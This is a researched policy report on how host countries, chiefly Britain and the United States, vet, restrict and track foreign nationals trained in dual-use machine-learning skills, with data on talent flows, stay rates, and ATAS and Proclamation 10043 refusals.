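# Controls on foreign nationals trained in dual-use AI skills after fellowships and exchanges

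## What skills are at issue, and who acquires them?

Countries with strong universities and AI companies teach machine learning to many foreigners. A foreign trainee is a student, fellow, visiting researcher or junior employee who is neither a national nor a permanent resident of the host country, where the training takes place. Nearly everything trainees learn is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. Some host governments fear that trainees will use their skills in weapons or surveillance programmes at home. These governments have tried to vet applicants, limit what trainees can access and, more rarely, keep track of them afterwards. Much the same argument arose over nuclear engineering decades earlier.

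The training is lawful, unlike theft or espionage. The United States is the main host of foreign AI trainees and China is the main source, so most of the evidence concerns Chinese researchers in America.

### What a trainee learns

Skill in frontier machine learning, the kind that goes into the most capable current models, has three layers: published methods, practical know-how and secrets.

Published methods are the model designs, training algorithms and mathematical results that anyone can find in papers, textbooks and open code. Although a good teacher may help a student in Boston learn them faster, a student in Chengdu can read the same papers just as soon.

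Making the methods work at scale takes practical know-how. A large training job can run for weeks on thousands of chips, some of which fail, and the loss (the error score that training reduces) may jump for no obvious reason. Staff then have to decide whether to return to an earlier saved copy, skip a batch of data or look for a bug. They also have to filter and mix the training data. Reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal strengthens whatever the model tries that succeeds, requires tasks that the model cannot win by cheating, and evaluations require questions that have not leaked into the training set. Papers describe some of this know-how, but mostly the approaches that worked.

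Secrets are things an organisation deliberately keeps to itself, such as the weights of an unreleased model (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves), the exact data mixture, and the full recipe for a training run. A trainee sees them only inside the organisation that holds them, and only if it grants access. But a technique that one company keeps secret may appear in a rival's technical report within months.

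Much of the practical layer is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and contact with experts, and which written instructions do not fully convey. The philosopher Michael Polanyi named the idea in the 1950s. An experienced machine-learning engineer, for example, may glance at a jagged loss curve and correctly guess that the fault lies in the data loader. She can give reasons for the guess, but not a procedure that would lead a beginner to it. Tacit knowledge has also mattered in weapons programmes, where people who had the drawings still struggled without colleagues who had done the work.

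It is less clear how much of machine learning is tacit in this sense. The work is done in code, which can be copied perfectly, and a beginner can practise on small models for very little money. In *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, Denis Simon (2026), a specialist on Chinese science policy, writes that Chinese bottlenecks remain where tacit knowledge matters, but his example is leading-edge semiconductors, not AI. If AI know-how is easier to pick up at home than chip-making, refusing or restricting an AI trainee delays the home country less.

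Civilian and military AI skills are hard to separate, as object detection shows. This is the training of a network to find and label things in images. A doctoral student might learn to train a detector that counts flooded houses in aerial photographs, so that relief agencies know where to send boats. The same student could then train one that picks out armoured vehicles for an artillery unit. The labelled pictures and the equipment would differ, but the training loop, the debugging and the tests on blurred or half-hidden objects would be almost identical. A supervisor could not tell from the flood project which use would come later.

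### How trainees get in

The routes into this training differ a good deal in how long they last and how close they bring a person to secrets.

| Route | Usual length | What the trainee can reach | Who selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | One or two years for a master's, around five for a doctorate | Courses, a research group's code and habits, university computing | The university |
| Government exchange | Often an academic year or more | Whatever the host university or institute opens to visitors | Governments or their joint commissions, with the host's agreement |
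| Short fellowship | Weeks to months | One project and its mentor, sometimes a company's tools | The organisation running it, often the mentor personally |
| Visiting post | Months to five years | Seminars, drafts and unpublished results of one group | The professor or department that sends the invitation |
| Laboratory job | Several years, often leading to settlement | Internal code and training runs, in some posts the weights | The employer |

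The state chooses the participants only in government exchanges. On every other route, a professor, university or company selects people for their talent, and the state checks the choice afterwards, usually when it issues the visa.

*Immigration Policy and the U.S. AI Sector* (Arnold, Heston and colleagues, 2019) gives the best account of the visas that foreign nationals use to train and work in AI in the United States, though it describes the rules as they then stood. Under those rules, degree students arrive on F-1 visas, which have no annual cap and last as long as the studies do. Graduates in science and engineering can then work for up to three years under Optional Practical Training (OPT). Visiting scholars mostly use the J-1 exchange visa, which also covers six-month academic visits and company traineeships of a year to eighteen months. People who take laboratory jobs usually do so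 on an H-1B visa, which lasts three years and can be renewed once.

Students are the largest group. Arnold and colleagues estimated that ten to fifteen thousand people with significant AI skills entered OPT each year, compared with several thousand on new H-1B visas and a few thousand on J-1s. They called these figures provisional. The estimates predate the pandemic and the visa restrictions of 2020, so they indicate only rough proportions. In 2017, by their count, foreigners on temporary visas made up 62 per cent of doctoral students and 70 per cent of master's students in American computer science, information science and computer engineering. Simon puts the number of Chinese students of mathematics and computer science in the United States at about 62,800 in 2024–25, with another 47,300 in engineering. Total Chinese enrolment peaked at 372,000 in 2019.

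One person can also move through several of these routes. A student can become an OPT worker, then an H-1B employee, then a permanent resident, at which point he or she is no longer a foreign trainee. People may well have green cards by the time they see an American laboratory's most closely held secrets.

### Where they come from

No government publishes a count of foreign AI trainees. The usual substitute is a count of people who publish at NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, which accepts roughly a quarter of submitted papers. The think tank MacroPolo first made this count for the 2019 conference and repeated it for 2022. Its staff looked up where each author did undergraduate and graduate study and where each worked at the time.

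"Origin" in these counts means the country of the first degree. A Chinese citizen who went to college in Toronto counts as Canadian, and a naturalised American whose first degree is from Tsinghua University in Beijing counts as Chinese. Export and visa law is mostly based on nationality, so the figures match the legal categories only roughly. The early samples were also small. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* gives 675 authors for 2019 and 867 for 2022. The margin of error for 2022 was seven percentage points, and it was wider for any subgroup.

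MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) put the Chinese-origin share of authors at 29 per cent in 2019 and 47 per cent in 2022. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, took over the series. *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Carnegie published in September 2026, covers more than 10,000 authors from the 2025 conference. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang found that 57 per cent of them had first degrees from China and 13 per cent from the United States, and that 41 per cent now work in China and 34 per cent in the United States. Three years earlier, 27 per cent worked in China and 46 per cent in the United States.

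In 2026 The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers from the same conference and got a similar result. It estimated that about half of the authors had earned their first degrees in China, and that 37 per cent worked for Chinese organisations and 32 per cent for American ones.

China produces more of these researchers than it used to, and a smaller share of them leave. According to the Carnegie Endowment, 69 per cent of Chinese-origin authors worked in China in 2025, up from 57 per cent in 2022. The Chinese-origin share of authors working in the United States also rose, by four percentage points, because a smaller fraction of a much larger pool can still be more people. India shows a weaker version of the same shift. MacroPolo reported that nearly all Indian-origin authors in the 2019 sample had gone abroad, while a fifth of those in the 2022 sample worked in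 India.

NeurIPS papers are a skewed measure of AI talent. The Economist pointed out that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while leading American talent increasingly works in secretive company laboratories that publish little. Both effects inflate China's share. A further problem for controls is that the counts track people who invent methods better than those with the most practical know-how. The engineer who keeps a training run going may never appear on a conference paper.

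### How many stay and how many return

A stay rate is the share of foreign graduates still in the host country a given number of years after their degree. Only some of the figures cited are stay rates in this sense, and the others measure different things.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University found in its report *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States* that 91 per cent of Chinese students who took AI doctorates in America were still there five years later. Simon cites later National Science Foundation data for all of science and engineering, which show that 83 per cent of Chinese students who earned American doctorates in 2017–19 remained in 2023. He puts the rate for earlier graduates at 85 to 95 per cent after at least five years. This suggests some decline, but the broader data cannot show whether the rate also fell among AI graduates.

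MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) reported that 88 per cent of Chinese researchers in its 2019 sample who had finished graduate study in the United States stayed to work there, and 10 per cent went back to China. These figures combine recent graduates and experienced researchers, and do not track where people worked a fixed number of years after their degree.

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Carnegie researchers Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) traced the 100 Chinese-origin authors in the 2019 sample who were at American institutions that year. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. With only 100 people, chance alone could move the 87 by six or seven either way. The group also included people who had already settled, so the figure measures how well the United States keeps researchers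 it already has. CSET's *Voices of Innovation* also found that 87 per cent of the leading foreign-born or foreign-educated AI researchers in the United States, from all countries, still had an American affiliation in September 2022.

The Economist found that among Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors who had earned graduate degrees abroad, 12 per cent had returned to China in 2019 and 28 per cent in 2025. This is compatible with Sheehan and Zhuang's findings, because they followed a fixed group from 2019, while The Economist compared two different groups. The later group includes many people who finished their degrees after relations between the two governments had worsened. The Economist also counted graduates of every foreign country, not just the United States. Its 28 per cent figure is probably too high for all Chinese graduates of foreign programmes, because people who join secretive American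 companies drop out of the conference record while professors in Beijing stay in it. Even so, recent trainees most likely go home more often than the older stay rates imply.

Other sciences show the same movement. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026) counts 31 scientists returning to China in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. More than half of all those who returned over that period came from the United States. These data may not yet reflect the newest American measures. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives*, a news agency report on the Carnegie study, cites experts who warn that many of the researchers in the study chose America before the recent visa restrictions and funding cuts.

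A few returnees can matter a great deal. Of the ten in Sheehan and Zhuang's group, two founded companies, two took leading posts at large technology firms and five became professors at top Chinese universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, where he was lead author on widely cited papers. He returned in 2023 and founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models many American start-ups now build on. Sheehan and Zhuang present this as a commercial story with no military side. Still, it shows that a high stay rate should only partly reassure a government worried about skills, since a single able returnee can teach a whole company.

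Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart, writing for the Hoover Institution (2026), traced the careers of 356 researchers credited on seven papers by DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model startled its American rivals in January 2025. Of the 271 whose affiliations they found, 145 (53.5 per cent) had never worked or studied outside Chinese institutions. Eighty had at some point had an American affiliation, and most of them are now in China. This is little evidence of how often American trainees return, because anyone who writes papers for DeepSeek is likely to be in China already. Johnston and Zegart also report that the length of a stay in America did not predict whether a person went back, but the evidence is weak because only 13 people in the pool had spent five years or more there.

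The 145 matter more for the design of controls because no visa officer in Washington or London ever had to make a decision about them. A host country can influence only the foreign talent that passes through its own institutions. This group is likely to grow, since China now graduates more people than the United States in AI-relevant subjects at both bachelor's and doctoral level, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025).

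These studies track people's employers and addresses, but none records what they work on. Someone listed as "returned" may be designing shopping recommendations, while someone listed as "stayed" may be advising a foreign ministry by video call.

### Where a state can act

A host country can intervene when it admits a person, during the training by controlling what they can access, when they leave, and afterwards. At each stage it has less power over the person but could know more about them.

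A state has almost complete discretion over admission, since foreigners abroad have few rights to enter. But it has to predict what a 23-year-old will do over the next twenty years from a transcript, a research proposal and a list of past employers. Refusal keeps the applicant from all the practical know-how on offer in that country, which no later measure can do, but it doesn't restrict access to published methods.

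Once a trainee has arrived, the host can restrict access to particular things, such as model weights, a cluster of chips or a defence-funded project. In the United States, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national legally counts as an export even if it happens inside the country. Such restrictions work best for secrets, which an organisation can identify and password-protect. They work badly for know-how, because a trainee who was kept out of conversations about why a model run failed would get little training.

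Officials can search a departing trainee's laptop for stolen files, but they cannot take back what the trainee has learned. A government can still influence whether trainees leave by making it easy or hard for them to stay and work. American rules do both. Optional Practical Training (OPT) lets graduates stay for up to three more years, while many exchange visitors on J-1 visas must spend two years at home before they can apply for another status, though Arnold and colleagues note that the government can often waive this requirement.

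Once former trainees leave the host country, they live under another government's law. The host can refuse them a later visa, try to enforce in court any agreement they signed, or restrict how its own companies and universities work with them. It can also attempt follow-up, a systematic effort to learn where former trainees work and what they work on. Sheehan and Zhuang found where 100 people worked, but all of them had published under their own names. Someone who joins a military laboratory may stop publishing and so be harder to trace.

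## How does a host country vet an applicant by subject and by person?

Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) runs a security check for foreign postgraduates and researchers called the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS). Applicants in certain subjects need an ATAS certificate unless they hold an exempt nationality, and most need it before they can apply for a visa. To grant one, officials have to judge whether the subject could help a foreign weapons programme and whether the applicant might take the knowledge there. They can assess the subject largely from a published list, but they must predict in private what the applicant will do.

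### Which AI trainees need a certificate

*Immigration Rules Appendix ATAS* identifies subjects by the codes that British universities use to classify courses. The list has separate codes for artificial intelligence, computer science, software engineering, information technology, information systems, mathematics and operational research. But these entries apply only to doctorates, master's degrees by research and research jobs. The list for taught master's degrees has only seven subjects, including physics, materials science and aerospace engineering. None of the seven is in computing, so a foreign student can take a taught master's in AI without an ATAS check.

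That gap is defensible because a taught course mostly covers published methods, while a doctorate passes on practical know-how. The rules for employees are harder to defend on the same reasoning. A foreign worker needs a certificate only if the employer also holds a licence to sponsor students, the job falls under one of 21 occupation codes, and the work includes research at doctoral level or above in a listed subject. The codes cover scientists, engineers, lecturers, research managers and laboratory technicians, but not programmers or other software staff. An AI company that enrols no students would not normally hold the licence. A junior engineer who can read internal training logs at a London AI company therefore goes through only the ordinary visa checks, while officials vet a doctoral student whose thesis will appear online.

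Two visa routes leave smaller gaps inside universities. According to the FCDO's official applicant guidance, *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*, people on a Global Talent visa, which is for leading or promising people in a field, can take university research jobs without an ATAS certificate. People on a Graduate visa, which lets them stay and work for a time after a British degree, need a certificate only for further study.

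The scheme exempts nationals of 38 countries: the members of the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Dual nationals need only one exempt passport. For example, a dual national of Iran and France whose British visa is linked to the French passport needs no certificate, but would need one if they held only the Iranian passport. Permanent residents of Britain are also exempt.

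### From offer to certificate

An applicant normally starts with an offer, because the university or research institute has to supply the subject code and agree the description of the work. The applicant then fills in a free online form, listing previous degrees, jobs, all published papers and the source of funding, and explaining any gaps in employment. Two referees must be available, one from the applicant's home country, and ideally both have known the applicant for more than three years. A research student also names the main supervisor and describes the project. An employed researcher adds a statement of future ambitions and reasons for wanting to work in the area.

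Officials compare these answers with academic and official records and with any earlier ATAS applications. They treat an unexplained inconsistency as false information and refuse the application. Shortly before the scheme started in 2007, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, the FCDO's predecessor, told Parliament that it would assess applicants with help from defence intelligence and the intelligence agencies. The Information Tribunal later heard a dispute about the scheme's records and noted that the more difficult cases went to a Denials Committee and that an applicant's nationality could well be relevant.

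A refused applicant can appeal by email, or wait 90 days and apply again for the same course, but may never learn the reason for the refusal. *Rammell backs vetting system* (Corbyn, 2008) described a student who had a master's in materials from the University of Manchester and a research council scholarship, but could not start a doctorate in the same department. He said officials rejected his appeal "without giving any reason".

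A certificate covers one course or research post at a named institution. The holder has six months to use it in a visa application, and it then lasts for the whole course or project, as long as the visa does. Universities also tie their own paperwork to the certificate. Hansard's *Written Corrections* (2026) records that the University of St Andrews will not issue a confirmation of acceptance, which a student needs for the visa, until the check is complete. A slow decision therefore delays every later step, and some applicants go elsewhere.

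A student must apply for a new certificate within 28 days of learning that the course content or research proposal has changed, or that the finishing date will be delayed by more than three months. The student also needs a new certificate if their main supervisor changes. They can usually keep studying in the meantime. An employed researcher must reapply after changing institution, job title or research scope.

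In machine learning it is often unclear when a proposal has changed. A student whose detector counts flooded houses, for example, might spend three months on vehicles because they make a better test, and nobody would think of it as a new proposal because her supervisor and thesis title are the same. The 28-day rule should catch a move from computer vision to robotics. It will often miss smaller shifts that bring a civilian project closer to a military one, because it relies on the student and the supervisor to notice them.

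The FCDO keeps applicants' data for 20 years and can share it with other agencies and foreign governments, according to its privacy notice. The stated reason for keeping it that long is to help assess any later ATAS application. The records can therefore help officials vet people who reapply, but they aren't a way to track people after they leave.

### How the check widened

Britain began with a voluntary scheme in 1994. The government asked universities to refer research applicants from ten "countries of concern" who wanted to work in high-risk fields, according to The Scientist's *UK to review PhD visa vetting*. Cambridge opted out. MPs found it unacceptable that only 70 per cent of institutions in the government's medium-concern category had agreed to refer applicants, as Times Higher Education's *Student vetting reviewed* reported. A university that took part could also lose fee-paying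 students to one that did not. ATAS removed that disadvantage in November 2007 by making the certificate a condition of the visa. It also dropped the ten-country list and covered every nationality outside the European Economic Area, although the government later exempted several allies.

The scheme covered computing from the start, but its stated purpose was then to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and few AI theses bear on those. In October 2020 the government extended it to advanced conventional military technology, as HM Government (2021) recorded in its annual report on export controls. This probably mattered more for AI than any edit to the subject list, because a doctorate in a field such as computer vision is much more relevant to guiding drones than to enriching uranium.

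The other extension closed a loophole. Until 2021 the scheme covered students but not employees, so a foreign postdoctoral researcher could work without a certificate beside a doctoral student who needed one. In *Expansions to the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)* (2021), a letter to universities, FCDO announced that researchers would need certificates from 21 May of that year. It made the change because, it said, closer links between military and civilian research had made British universities more of a target. The Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Statement of Changes in Immigration Rules* (2021) added that vetting would keep universities from inadvertently helping foreign military programmes.

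### Applications and refusals

Refusals used to be very rare. They became much more common after these extensions, though most applicants still succeed.

| Period | Applications | Refusals | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year, from November 2007 | 12,373 | 71 | 0.6% |
| 2016 | about 20,000, judging by nearby years | 13 | under 0.1% |
| 2020 | about 20,000 | 128 | about 0.6% |
| 2022 | over 49,000 | 1,104 | about 2% |
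| 2024 | – | – | about 3% |
| 2025 | 35,000 to 40,000 | – | – |

The first-year figures come from Corbyn, and the 2022 application count comes from a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament (2022), a website that republishes parliamentary records. The FCDO gave the 2024 refusal rate to Times Higher Education for *‘Serious failings’ in UK security checks on researchers* (2026). It also said that applications had doubled since 2020 to nearly 40,000 a year, and the rough 2020 total is based on that statement.

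Between 2016 and 2022 refusals rose about 85-fold while applications grew only about two and a half times, so more applicants cannot explain the rise. The wider military purpose, the arrival of employed researchers and greater official suspicion of China probably explain a good part of it. The 2020 figure is a poor baseline because the FCDO closed the scheme in April of that year. The refusal totals may also include people whose forms were false or incomplete, because officials refuse them as well as people they consider a risk.

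Seema Malhotra, a Foreign Office minister, told MPs in January 2026 that there had been about 17,000 applications in 2017 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). But the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 Request* (2018), a reply written a few weeks after the year ended, put the number received at 19,300. The minister may have been counting people, though nobody has confirmed this. In the scheme's first year, 11,091 people made 12,373 applications, and at the same ratio 19,300 applications would come from about 17,300 people. The earlier reply is the better source for applications because it was written closer to the events and specifies applications. Based on its figure, applications grew by about 80 per cent from 2017 to 2025, whereas the minister's figures imply that they doubled.

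Her figure of about 35,000 for 2025 also looks a little low. Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025), a written answer, gives 33,945 applications by 13 November, or around 750 a week. A total of 35,000 would leave only about 1,000 for the last seven weeks. Even a total nearer 40,000 would be well below the 2022 peak, so demand has not kept climbing.

In 2015 The Independent's *Foreign students banned from British university science courses* reported that the scheme had barred 739 students, without giving a period. HuffPost UK's *Hundreds Of Foreign Students Banned From Studying In The UK* presented this as 739 of the previous year's 20,000 applications. That would mean a refusal rate of nearly 4 per cent, followed two years later by only 13 refusals. The figure is more plausibly a running total since 2007, which would average roughly 100 a year.

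The government publishes no breakdown by country. The Foreign Office refused a 2010 request for decisions by nationality and subject. ICO's *Foreign and Commonwealth Office* (2011), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office, upheld the refusal on national security grounds, and the tribunal dismissed an appeal. In an answer on Parallel Parliament, ministers gave MPs the same reason for withholding the numbers for Chinese citizens. In 2023 they instead said that they published only overall figures because the scheme was "country-agnostic" (Parallel Parliament, 2023).

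The security argument is stronger than the "country-agnostic" one, which is weak for a scheme that exempts 38 nationalities. A foreign government could use a table of refusals by nationality and subject to see which applications get through, and steer its people accordingly. Without such a table, outsiders cannot work out how many of the 1,104 refusals in 2022 involved AI, or whether officials treat an Indian applicant differently from a Chinese one with a similar record.

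### Three other designs

In the United States, vetting starts with the visa interview. A consular officer who learns that an applicant will work in a sensitive field can consult the Technology Alert List, a State Department guide to technologies of concern. A 2002 version of the list put artificial intelligence and pattern recognition under robotics. If the officer suspects the applicant might unlawfully export controlled technology, he or she requests a Visas Mantis review. The State Department then asks the FBI and other agencies what they know about the person.

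This design covers people ATAS misses, because any visa applicant can trigger a review, including an engineer coming to work for a company. The useful evidence is what the agencies already hold, such as intelligence about a past employer, so it does not depend on the applicant's honesty. But the process starts with an officer who has only a few minutes and a short description of the work. A student who changes topic after arriving is not checked again until they apply for another visa.

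The legal test is also narrow, since it concerns only unlawful exports. Someone who learns published methods at an American university and takes them home has broken no export law, so even certain knowledge that the person will later work on weapons may not meet the test.

Since April 2024, the Australian government has been able to refuse a visa if it finds an "unreasonable risk of an unwanted transfer of critical technology", a category that includes artificial intelligence. The transfer doesn't have to be illegal and can be indirect, so a conversation with former colleagues could count. Postgraduate research students also need approval before they move into a critical-technology subject, whereas under the British rule the check can come up to 28 days after the change.

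The phrase "unreasonable risk" gives officials wide discretion. A duty to return to a military institute would be strong evidence of such a risk, and a history of purely commercial work would be evidence against it. Officials can learn about both from a form, but not whether the applicant will face pressure to share knowledge later, which may matter more when the concern is an indirect transfer.

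In April 2025, the Dutch government opened a public consultation on a draft knowledge-security screening bill. The draft would require researchers and master's students to pass a government screening before they work with designated sensitive technologies at Dutch institutions. At that stage, the bill still had to go to the Council of State, which advises on legislation, and then through both houses of parliament.

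The Dutch screening is new mainly in its timing. ATAS and Visas Mantis checks are mostly tied to a visa, whereas the Dutch check would be tied to access to the knowledge, so someone already in the country could be screened on joining a sensitive project. Officials would then know much more about the actual work than a visa officer does and could compare it with the person's earlier jobs and sponsors, but they would know no more about where the person will be in ten years.

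### How well a file predicts later use

The most informative evidence concerns commitments that an applicant has already made. Suppose a scholarship obliges its holder to return to a particular defence laboratory, and the proposed thesis is on a problem that the laboratory publishes about. An official has a fairly good idea of what will happen next. Past work on missile guidance would be weaker evidence, since people change fields. Talent is weaker still. Nearly everyone who wins a doctoral place in machine learning could be useful to a weapons programme, so ability does little to separate one applicant from another. (Whether an institutional tie alone should be enough for refusal is a separate dispute.)

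An applicant may not know some of the relevant facts. Kingsley Napley's *MI5 Espionage Alert* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a warning about the China General Technology Research Institute that Britain's Security Service issued on 30 September 2026. According to the warning, the institute mainly funds research that improves the spying tools of China's Ministry of State Security. More than 100 academics with British affiliations had contributed to projects it funded, in fields including AI, and some may not have known where the money came from. They were not visa applicants, but an applicant in the same position could honestly name the wrong funder on a form.

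Public records also have gaps. Digital Science (2026), a company that sells research data, looked for people who had been affiliated both with an American institution and with an organisation on a government restriction list. It found that nearly half had held the American affiliation for two years or less, and that only about 2 per cent of researchers had both kinds of affiliation in the same year. While short-term visitors are in America, their papers usually carry the host's name, so a search of that period can miss the earlier tie. The company has a commercial interest in more screening, but this explanation is plausible.

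Searches can also overstate an applicant's ties. Military Times' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026) described Pentagon plans to automate the screening of academics with military grants, after an inspector found two overseers responsible for more than 27,000 awards. University representatives warned that earlier AI-assisted reviews had misread collaborations between American and Chinese scientists, and critics feared that software would confuse the timing and nature of a partnership. These checks apply to grant holders, but visa officials use much the same material. A database can record both a joint paper from eight years ago and a current salary from the same institute as a "link".

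Even when applicants' files are accurate, the number of refusals cannot by itself show whether officials are choosing well, because nobody knows how many applicants would later take British training into a weapons programme. Suppose that 35,000 people apply and officials refuse 3 per cent of them, or 1,050. If one applicant in 1,000 would take the training into a weapons programme, there are 35 such people, and officials who caught 28 of them would also refuse 1,022 people who would not. If the rate were one in 100, officials who caught the same share would make 280 correct refusals and 770 mistaken ones.

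It is hard to learn from past decisions for the same reason. Refused applicants never received the training, so no one can tell from their later careers what they would have done with it. To find out which approvals were mistakes, the FCDO would have to know where certificate holders went and what they worked on. When an MP asked in 2022 what assessment the government had made of the scheme's effectiveness, the minister gave the number of applications and the number running late, and promised better IT.

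## Can applicants be refused because of their university or nationality?

An official who cannot predict what one applicant will do may still refuse everyone in a category. The United States does this to graduates of certain Chinese universities, and rules against weapons proliferation have singled out Iranians and North Koreans by nationality. Categories are simple to apply, since a degree certificate or a passport is easier to verify than a statement of future plans. They also lead officials to refuse people about whom they have no other concerns.

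### Who falls under Proclamation 10043

The White House's *Proclamation 10043*, which President Trump signed on 29 May 2020, suspends the entry of certain Chinese graduate students and researchers. Its main legal basis is section 212(f) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, which lets a president bar any class of foreigners whose entry he finds detrimental to American interests. As Thomas (2020) noted in *Trump Clamps Down on Chinese Grad Students and Researchers*, the Supreme Court had already read that power broadly in 2018, when it ruled on Trump's earlier travel bans.

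The order applies to Chinese nationals who want an F or J visa for study or research above undergraduate level and who have a tie to a Chinese organisation that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion. The order defines this as China's efforts to acquire foreign technology and divert it to the armed forces. A tie can be funding that the person currently receives, or past or present study, employment or research, however long ago, so a bachelor's degree from 2004 counts.

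Nationality and university therefore both matter. The order does not apply to a German with a degree from Beihang University in Beijing, or to a Chinese school-leaver who wants an American bachelor's degree. But if Beihang counts as a supporter of military-civil fusion, a Chinese citizen with a Beihang degree cannot take an American master's in AI without an exemption.

The exemptions are narrow. They cover green-card holders, spouses of citizens or green-card holders, members of the US armed forces and their families, and anyone whose entry is, in officials' view, in the national interest. People in fields that "would not contribute" to military-civil fusion are also exempt, but this is little help to AI trainees because a State Department fact sheet names AI among the covered fields, according to Law and Border, an immigration lawyer's website. The order does not apply to H-1B work visas,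 so it leaves the same gap for company engineers as the British scheme.

The State Department alone decides who is covered. Its consular staff screen applicants with the National Targeting Center, a unit of the border agency, and neither has published its lists of the organisations and fields that count. Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents universities, told the international education outlet The PIE News that the department regards both lists as a national security matter.

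Keeping the list secret makes it harder for Beijing to send people through universities that are not on it. But it also means that an 18-year-old in Harbin may not know that a choice of university could later rule out graduate study in America, and that American universities cannot check whether every consulate applies the same standard. In May 2021 a Cornell vice-provost, Wendy Wolford, complained to the secretary of state about "unclear, localized interpretations" of the order, according to *Students hit out at US visa refusals* (Zhu, 2021) in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. Refused applicants have little recourse because, under its express terms, the order creates no right enforceable in court.

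### How many people it blocks

The best-known estimate is that the order blocks 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese students a year. It comes from *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students*, a CSET paper by Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk (2021). The list is secret, so they assumed that it consisted mainly of 11 civilian universities on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names organisations subject to strict export controls. Seven of these are the "Seven Sons of National Defence", which China's industry ministry supervises and which have long had close links to Chinese arms makers.

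Chinese universities publish reports on what their graduates do next. In 2019 the 11 universities had about 86,000 graduates, of whom 8,779 went abroad for further study, including about 2,850 to the United States. Four of the universities gave only a total for all foreign countries, so the researchers assumed that 32 per cent of those students had gone to the United States, the average for the other seven. Nearly half of the 2,850 depends on that assumption. The largest figure, 724 students from Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, is one of these estimates. The total is still fairly robust, since it would fall by only about 300 if the true share at that university were 19 per cent, as at another listed university in Nanjing.

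The step from 2,850 to a range of 3,000 to 5,000 is much less certain. The reports omit people who worked for a few years before applying, people with a suspect employer or scholarship, and graduates of any other university on the list. Zwetsloot and colleagues added 150 to 2,150 people to account for these groups. The resulting range matched what unnamed officials had told reporters, but the researchers called it a low-confidence estimate. The range equals 16 to 27 per cent of the roughly 18,700 Chinese students who start American graduate programmes in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) each year.

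Actual refusals were lower than the CSET estimate. The PIE News, citing State Department data obtained by Forbes, reported 1,964 refusals in 2021, 47 of which applicants later overcame. The two figures are compatible, since the CSET estimate also counts people who never apply because they expect to be refused. Zwetsloot and colleagues thought these people might be the majority. The pandemic also reduced applications that year. According to Law and Border, the number of refusals can no longer be calculated from the department's figures for 2022.

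Officials have preferred smaller-sounding percentages. The US Embassy in Beijing told Caixin Global (2021), a Chinese business publication, that the order affected less than 2 per cent of Chinese applicants for student and exchange visas. That may well be right, but most of those applicants were never at risk, because the total includes undergraduates and students of subjects such as history. The 1,964 refusals would be roughly a tenth of the number of new Chinese graduate students in STEM, though some of those refused were researchers or students returning to finish a degree. The department also told university associations that the order affected less than 1 per cent of graduate students applying for visas. This is hard to reconcile with 1,964 refusals unless the comparison includes graduate students from every country.

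The order also asked the department to consider revoking visas it had already issued, and within four months the department had revoked more than 1,000. A student whose visa is revoked needs a new one to return after leaving the country, even for a funeral or a conference, but revocation does not in itself end the student's right to stay.

Returning students can be refused in the same way when they apply for a new visa. The PIE News, again drawing on Forbes, described a fifth-year doctoral student who worked on AI in transport and had lived in America since 2018. After she visited her family in China, the consulate refused her a visa to return because of the proclamation. She had to continue her work remotely and could not complete her doctorate. By then she had received most of the practical training the university could give her, so the refusal prevented her from getting the degree but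 kept little know-how from China. Caixin Global reported that a computer science student already enrolled in an American doctoral programme was similarly refused in Guangzhou in June 2021.

### The 2025 revocations and the nationality bills

On 28 May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with connections to the Communist Party or in "critical fields". All future applications from China would face extra scrutiny. When asked the next day which fields he meant, his spokeswoman declined to give examples (Ambrose, 2025, *US to ‘Aggressively Revoke’ Visas Held by Chinese Students*).

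Both tests were far broader than the proclamation's. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, estimated that if "critical fields" meant all 18 technologies that the government calls critical, the policy would reach more than 100,000 students from China and Hong Kong. The party test would be even worse at telling applicants apart. Kang, a law student, points out in *Visa Restrictions and the Scrutiny of Chinese Scholars in the United States* that the party has committees in every Chinese university. Almost any graduate therefore has some connection to it.

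No mass revocation followed, although the wording had seemed to signal one. In June Trump said an agreement with Beijing would let Chinese students keep coming to American universities, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000 of them. Kang writes that the administration partly scaled the plan back under pressure from universities, industry and trade negotiators, but kept the heightened scrutiny. Proclamation 10043 also stayed in force, as it had throughout Joe Biden's presidency.

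Some members of Congress want to drop the university test and refuse applicants by nationality alone. Senator Tom Cotton's SECURE CAMPUS Act of 2020 would have barred Chinese nationals from graduate study and research in any STEM subject, with an exception for Hong Kong residents and possible waivers for persecuted minorities. It did not pass. In March 2025 Representative Riley Moore introduced the Stop CCP VISAS Act, which would deny student and exchange visas to all Chinese nationals, whatever their subject.

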